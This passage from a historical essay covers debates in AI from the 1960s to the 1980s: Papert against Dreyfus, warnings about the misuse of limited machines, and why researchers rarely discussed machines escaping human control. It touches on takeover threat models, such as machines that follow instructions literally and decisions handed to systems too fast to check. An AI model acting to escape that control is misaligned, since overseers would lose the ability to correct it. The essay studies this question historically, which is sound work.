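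### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote the longest answer, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of getting almost all his facts wrong. Much of the reply is abuse, but it contains three good arguments.

Papert pointed out that Dreyfus held machines to a standard no person meets. A bettor who has not heard about the goldenrod will also lose money. Dreyfus had shown at most that a machine cannot consider everything. To show that machines must fall short of people, he would have had to show that they miss more of what matters, which is a question of degree.

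Papert also separated the claim that computers have some limit from the claim that the limit is near. The general arguments about infinite facts support only the first claim, and a limit is of no practical interest until someone says where it is. Dreyfus relied on the poor results of the previous ten years to argue that the limit was near. Papert replied that those results came from "puny machines", and that Dreyfus had never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

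Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. While a later paper by Dreyfus was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of the time and had made no prediction. This is a fair defence of the sentence, but it makes it harder to tell what limit he was claiming for machines. If he had not expected programs to stay weak at chess, it is unclear what he thought the weakness of the existing ones proved.

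By 2026, Dreyfus and Papert had each turned out to be right about something important. Muehlhauser judged Dreyfus's criticism of the methods of the 1960s largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Researchers did not get computers to understand ordinary language by writing more rules. The best chess programs eventually learned to judge positions from millions of games, so they did not need a definition of danger. Papert, like Moravec, was right that the size of the computer mattered enormously.

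Dreyfus described an alternative, quoting Shannon's suggestion that language and pattern recognition might need a machine in which no single component has a simple, easily described job. Neural networks broadly fit that description. But Dreyfus said that such a machine could not be a digital computer, and today's neural networks run on digital chips. He had failed to separate the method a program uses from the machine that runs it. Muehlhauser excuses some of this as loose wording, because Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed in the style of the time. But Dreyfus insisted in a later paper that no digital computer could behave intelligently, so loose wording does not explain the whole error.

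### How the dispute made the danger look idle

Dreyfus complained that philosophers and theologians were arguing about robots that could love or make moral choices as if someone had already built them or soon would. He wrote that the only reasonable question at present was how far a digital computer could do simple things such as playing games and reading sentences. He did not discuss whether intelligent machines would be safe, but to anyone who accepted his argument, there would seem to be little reason to plan for an ultraintelligent one.

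Dreyfus also gave readers a reason to distrust Wiener. In 1959, the year of the Chicago lecture, Wiener told a philosophy meeting in New York that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly until some point in the middle game, which no machine could then do. Dreyfus thought that Newell, Shaw and Simon's optimistic reports had misled Wiener. Papert denied that Simon had misled anyone and headed one part of his reply "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates". Either way, Wiener had overrated the machines of his day. But his warning about learning machines drew on Samuel's checkers program, not on chess, and Dreyfus agreed that computers did well at checkers.

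The failure of existing AI methods would mean there was nothing to worry about only if nobody found better ones, and Dreyfus did not believe that. He accepted that the brain is a physical device that produces intelligence, and he thought people might eventually build a different kind of machine that could do the same. His critique therefore gave reason to expect a longer wait, which does little to weaken Good's argument for preparing.

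The dispute also took up effort that might have gone into studying the consequences of intelligent machines. Papert believed that robots like those in Isaac Asimov's stories would bring "grave social and psychological problems". He wrote that he would have preferred to write an essay on how people and machines could live together, but that he had a more direct duty to answer Dreyfus. His reply dealt with chess, checkers and infinity instead. Turing's critics had likewise not discussed the consequences in the BBC broadcasts of the 1950s.

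### The misuse of limited machines

Other critics thought computers were dangerous because they were limited. Burck quoted several of them in 1964, including the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who said that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. Neisser argued that human thinking serves many motives at once, even when a person seems to be concentrating on one thing, while a computer works only on the problem it has been given. He thought this narrow focus was harmless in technical work, where success is easy to define. But it could be disastrous in military, economic or moral decisions, because people expect the decision-maker to do the right thing even when something unforeseen happens.

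Neisser reached Wiener's conclusion about goals without assuming that the machine was clever. He is less convincing when he treats machines that think like people as reassuring. People have often been dangerous, and a machine with human motives and much greater ability would be worse than most tyrants.

David Johnson, an academic, and Arthur Kobler, a psychologist, had published a similar warning in *Science*. Their example was a computer that plans a highway's route from physical measurements without accounting for whether the road will be ugly. They feared that people would accept such answers as complete, partly because many people are glad to escape responsibility. They also worried that military systems would react so fast that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to judge. Burck called their case one-sided and said that the existence of such warnings showed that people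 were unlikely to ignore them. That is a poor argument, because people have ignored many warnings.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the best-known case of this kind in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He thought researchers should not do some things at all, and should do others only with the greatest caution. He called a proposal to connect an animal's brain and visual system to a computer "simply obscene". Rosenberg (1988) quotes his main examples in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*.

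He was also suspicious of a programme to make computers understand speech, funded by the American military's research agency. He could see few uses for it except surveillance. He wrote that perhaps the only thing stopping governments from listening to more telephone calls was that a person eventually had to hear each one. A machine could discard the dull conversations and print out the rest. According to Rosenberg, AI researchers responded with "derision and charges of paranoia".

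The technical part of Weizenbaum's forecast has come true, as computers in 2026 can transcribe speech and pick out topics at very little cost. He was wrong to think that speech recognition had almost no other use, since people dictate messages with it and deaf people read its captions. But his reasoning about cost was sound and applies well beyond telephones. Some abuses are rare only because they take so many people's work, and a machine that does the work removes that protection, even if it has no will of its own and nothing close to human intelligence.

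Ivan Havel, a Czechoslovak researcher, disagreed with holding scientists responsible for misuse of their work. In a 1983 paper he wrote that nobody fully blames the inventor of the microphone for hidden microphones, because the wish to invade people's privacy came first. He thought it was better to cure the society that produces such wishes than to forbid a line of research. Havel was right that the wish comes first, but cost matters too, because a government that wants to listen to everyone does much less harm if it can't afford to.

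Concern about misuse is compatible with concern about takeover, and some remedies, such as keeping a person responsible for each important decision, would help with both. The misuse argument is incomplete because it places the fault with the user, so it does not cover Wiener's bottle factory, whose owner meant no harm.

### What people wrote about instead

In August 1983, researchers from Eastern and Western countries met at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria to discuss the future of AI. *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl and Vasko, 1983) collects eight contributions. The organisers had asked about AI's expected effects on society and the economy and invited speculation about the long term. This made the meeting a natural place to mention machine takeover, so the papers are a good test of the claim about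 the pioneers' successors.

Roger Schank and Stephen Slade of Yale reported that many people in AI believed computers could become "far more intelligent than people". They called this debatable, then discussed its benefits. They imagined one program winning a Nobel prize in the next century and another drawing up a country's budget based on what its leaders wanted and could get passed. The budget program was close to what Cade had feared, but they presented it as a promising application. They did not ask what would happen if its model of the leaders' goals was slightly wrong.

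Nils Nilsson, then president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, expected machines to be able to do nearly all the world's physical and mental work within about 50 years. He thought the hardest problem would be moving to an economy in which people's income did not depend on having a job. Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University worried that society would split between people who could profit from intelligent systems and those who could not.

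The British philosopher Margaret Boden came closest to the subject, but she raised it to criticise how others discussed it. She described a BBC programme in which a senior computer scientist from MIT, whom she did not name, forecast that super-intelligent machines would find people as dull as we would find talking chimpanzees interested only in bananas. He expected the machines to deal with the important problems and leave people to play. Boden was annoyed that he seemed pleased about this. She thought sensational talk about AI's wonders or dangers misled the public about what was possible and hid people's responsibility for what computers do.

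She had a good example of the latter. A television advertisement showed six computers from different manufacturers being asked which of them was the best, and all six named the same one. They were all running the same program, written by an employee of the winning firm, but viewers might conclude that they should choose that computer too. Her complaint about timing is weaker. She reasonably estimated that the capabilities in such reports would take decades, if they came at all, but decades are not long to prepare for something that could end human control.

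None of the eight contributions discusses how people might control a machine cleverer than themselves. This omission is the best evidence for a version of the later writers' claim. Many in the field expected such machines, but when participants at a meeting on the consequences of AI were invited to speculate about the long term, they wrote about employment, education and income.

Rosenberg's 1988 report discussed four concerns: work, privacy, decision-making and the organisation of society. On work, he discussed jobs becoming less skilled and computers monitoring employees. On privacy, he described officials comparing databases, for example to find someone who has sold land while claiming unemployment benefit, a practice that treats everyone in the files as a suspect. On social organisation, he asked how capitalist countries would ever come to share the wealth that machines produced. James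 Albus had proposed that workers own part of the robots that replaced them, but Rosenberg thought nobody had explained how to bring this about.

Rosenberg came close to discussing machine takeover in his section on decision-making. He thought that the growing use of computers must reduce the number of decisions people make, and that AI would speed this up in critical situations. He feared that expert systems would turn one version of disputed knowledge into something like a state religion. He mentioned takeover only as a theme of science fiction, citing Jack Williamson among others, although Wiener had made a serious argument about machines that follow instructions literally.

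Rosenberg's real case was the Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988. He blamed the ship's advanced electronics for failing to show that the plane was not diving to attack. The US Navy's inquiry found that the equipment had correctly recorded the plane climbing and that the crew had misread the data. The case is better evidence for Wiener's point about speed, since the crew had good information but only minutes to understand it.

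Writers on social impact thus discussed part of the takeover problem. They saw that people might gradually hand over decisions to machines and come to depend on the results, but they did not discuss what would change if a machine were more capable than anyone who could check it.

### Why the danger got so little attention

The weakness of the machines is the explanation with the most direct support, because researchers gave it themselves. Shannon did so in 1963. In 1964 two researchers compared themselves to pioneers at the edge of a continent who had so far tested their axes only on twigs. In 1983 Nagao wrote that robots could not soon replace many workers and that there was "time enough to think" about what AI might become. Researchers whose programs failed at simple tasks would naturally have found it hard to worry that one would take over the world.

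Fear of looking foolish may also explain why researchers said little about takeover. Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Tibor Vámos of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences complained in 1983 that the field's name encouraged science-fiction expectations and attracted charlatans. These remarks are direct evidence that researchers worried about their reputation, but only indirect evidence that this worry kept them quiet about takeover, since neither man said it had stopped him or anyone else from discussing a danger. The derision that greeted Weizenbaum makes this explanation more likely, because if researchers called a colleague paranoid for worrying about telephone tapping, one who worried about the end of human control could expect worse.

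Failed promises also discouraged warnings about machines taking over. At the 1984 panel on the "AI Winter", McDermott described a deep unease among experienced researchers and urged them to prevent a disaster "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public". By discipline, he meant restraint in making promises. But a warning that machines may take over implies that they will be able to, so a researcher who had learned not to promise such abilities could hardly give the warning. This helps explain why researchers said little about the dangers in the 1980s, but not why Simon and Minsky said little about them in the 1960s, when they made large promises freely.

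Patrick Winston, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1982 that when money was scarce, researchers who depended on grants had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" about their machines. The shortage may also have made them quieter about the risks, although none of them is on record as saying so, because a grant application that gained from promising a powerful machine would be weakened by a warning that the machine would be uncontrollable.

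None of these explanations covers the people who publicly predicted very capable machines. Nilsson predicted the end of human work, and Schank and Slade predicted a program that deserved a Nobel prize. Their writing suggests that they thought of even the most capable machine as a tool. Schank and Slade imagined household robots a hundred years ahead and remarked, "They will be our servants." Nilsson forecast that machines would do nearly all mental work by about 2033, which would include running companies, planning wars and designing the next machines. He wanted to know how people would then be paid.
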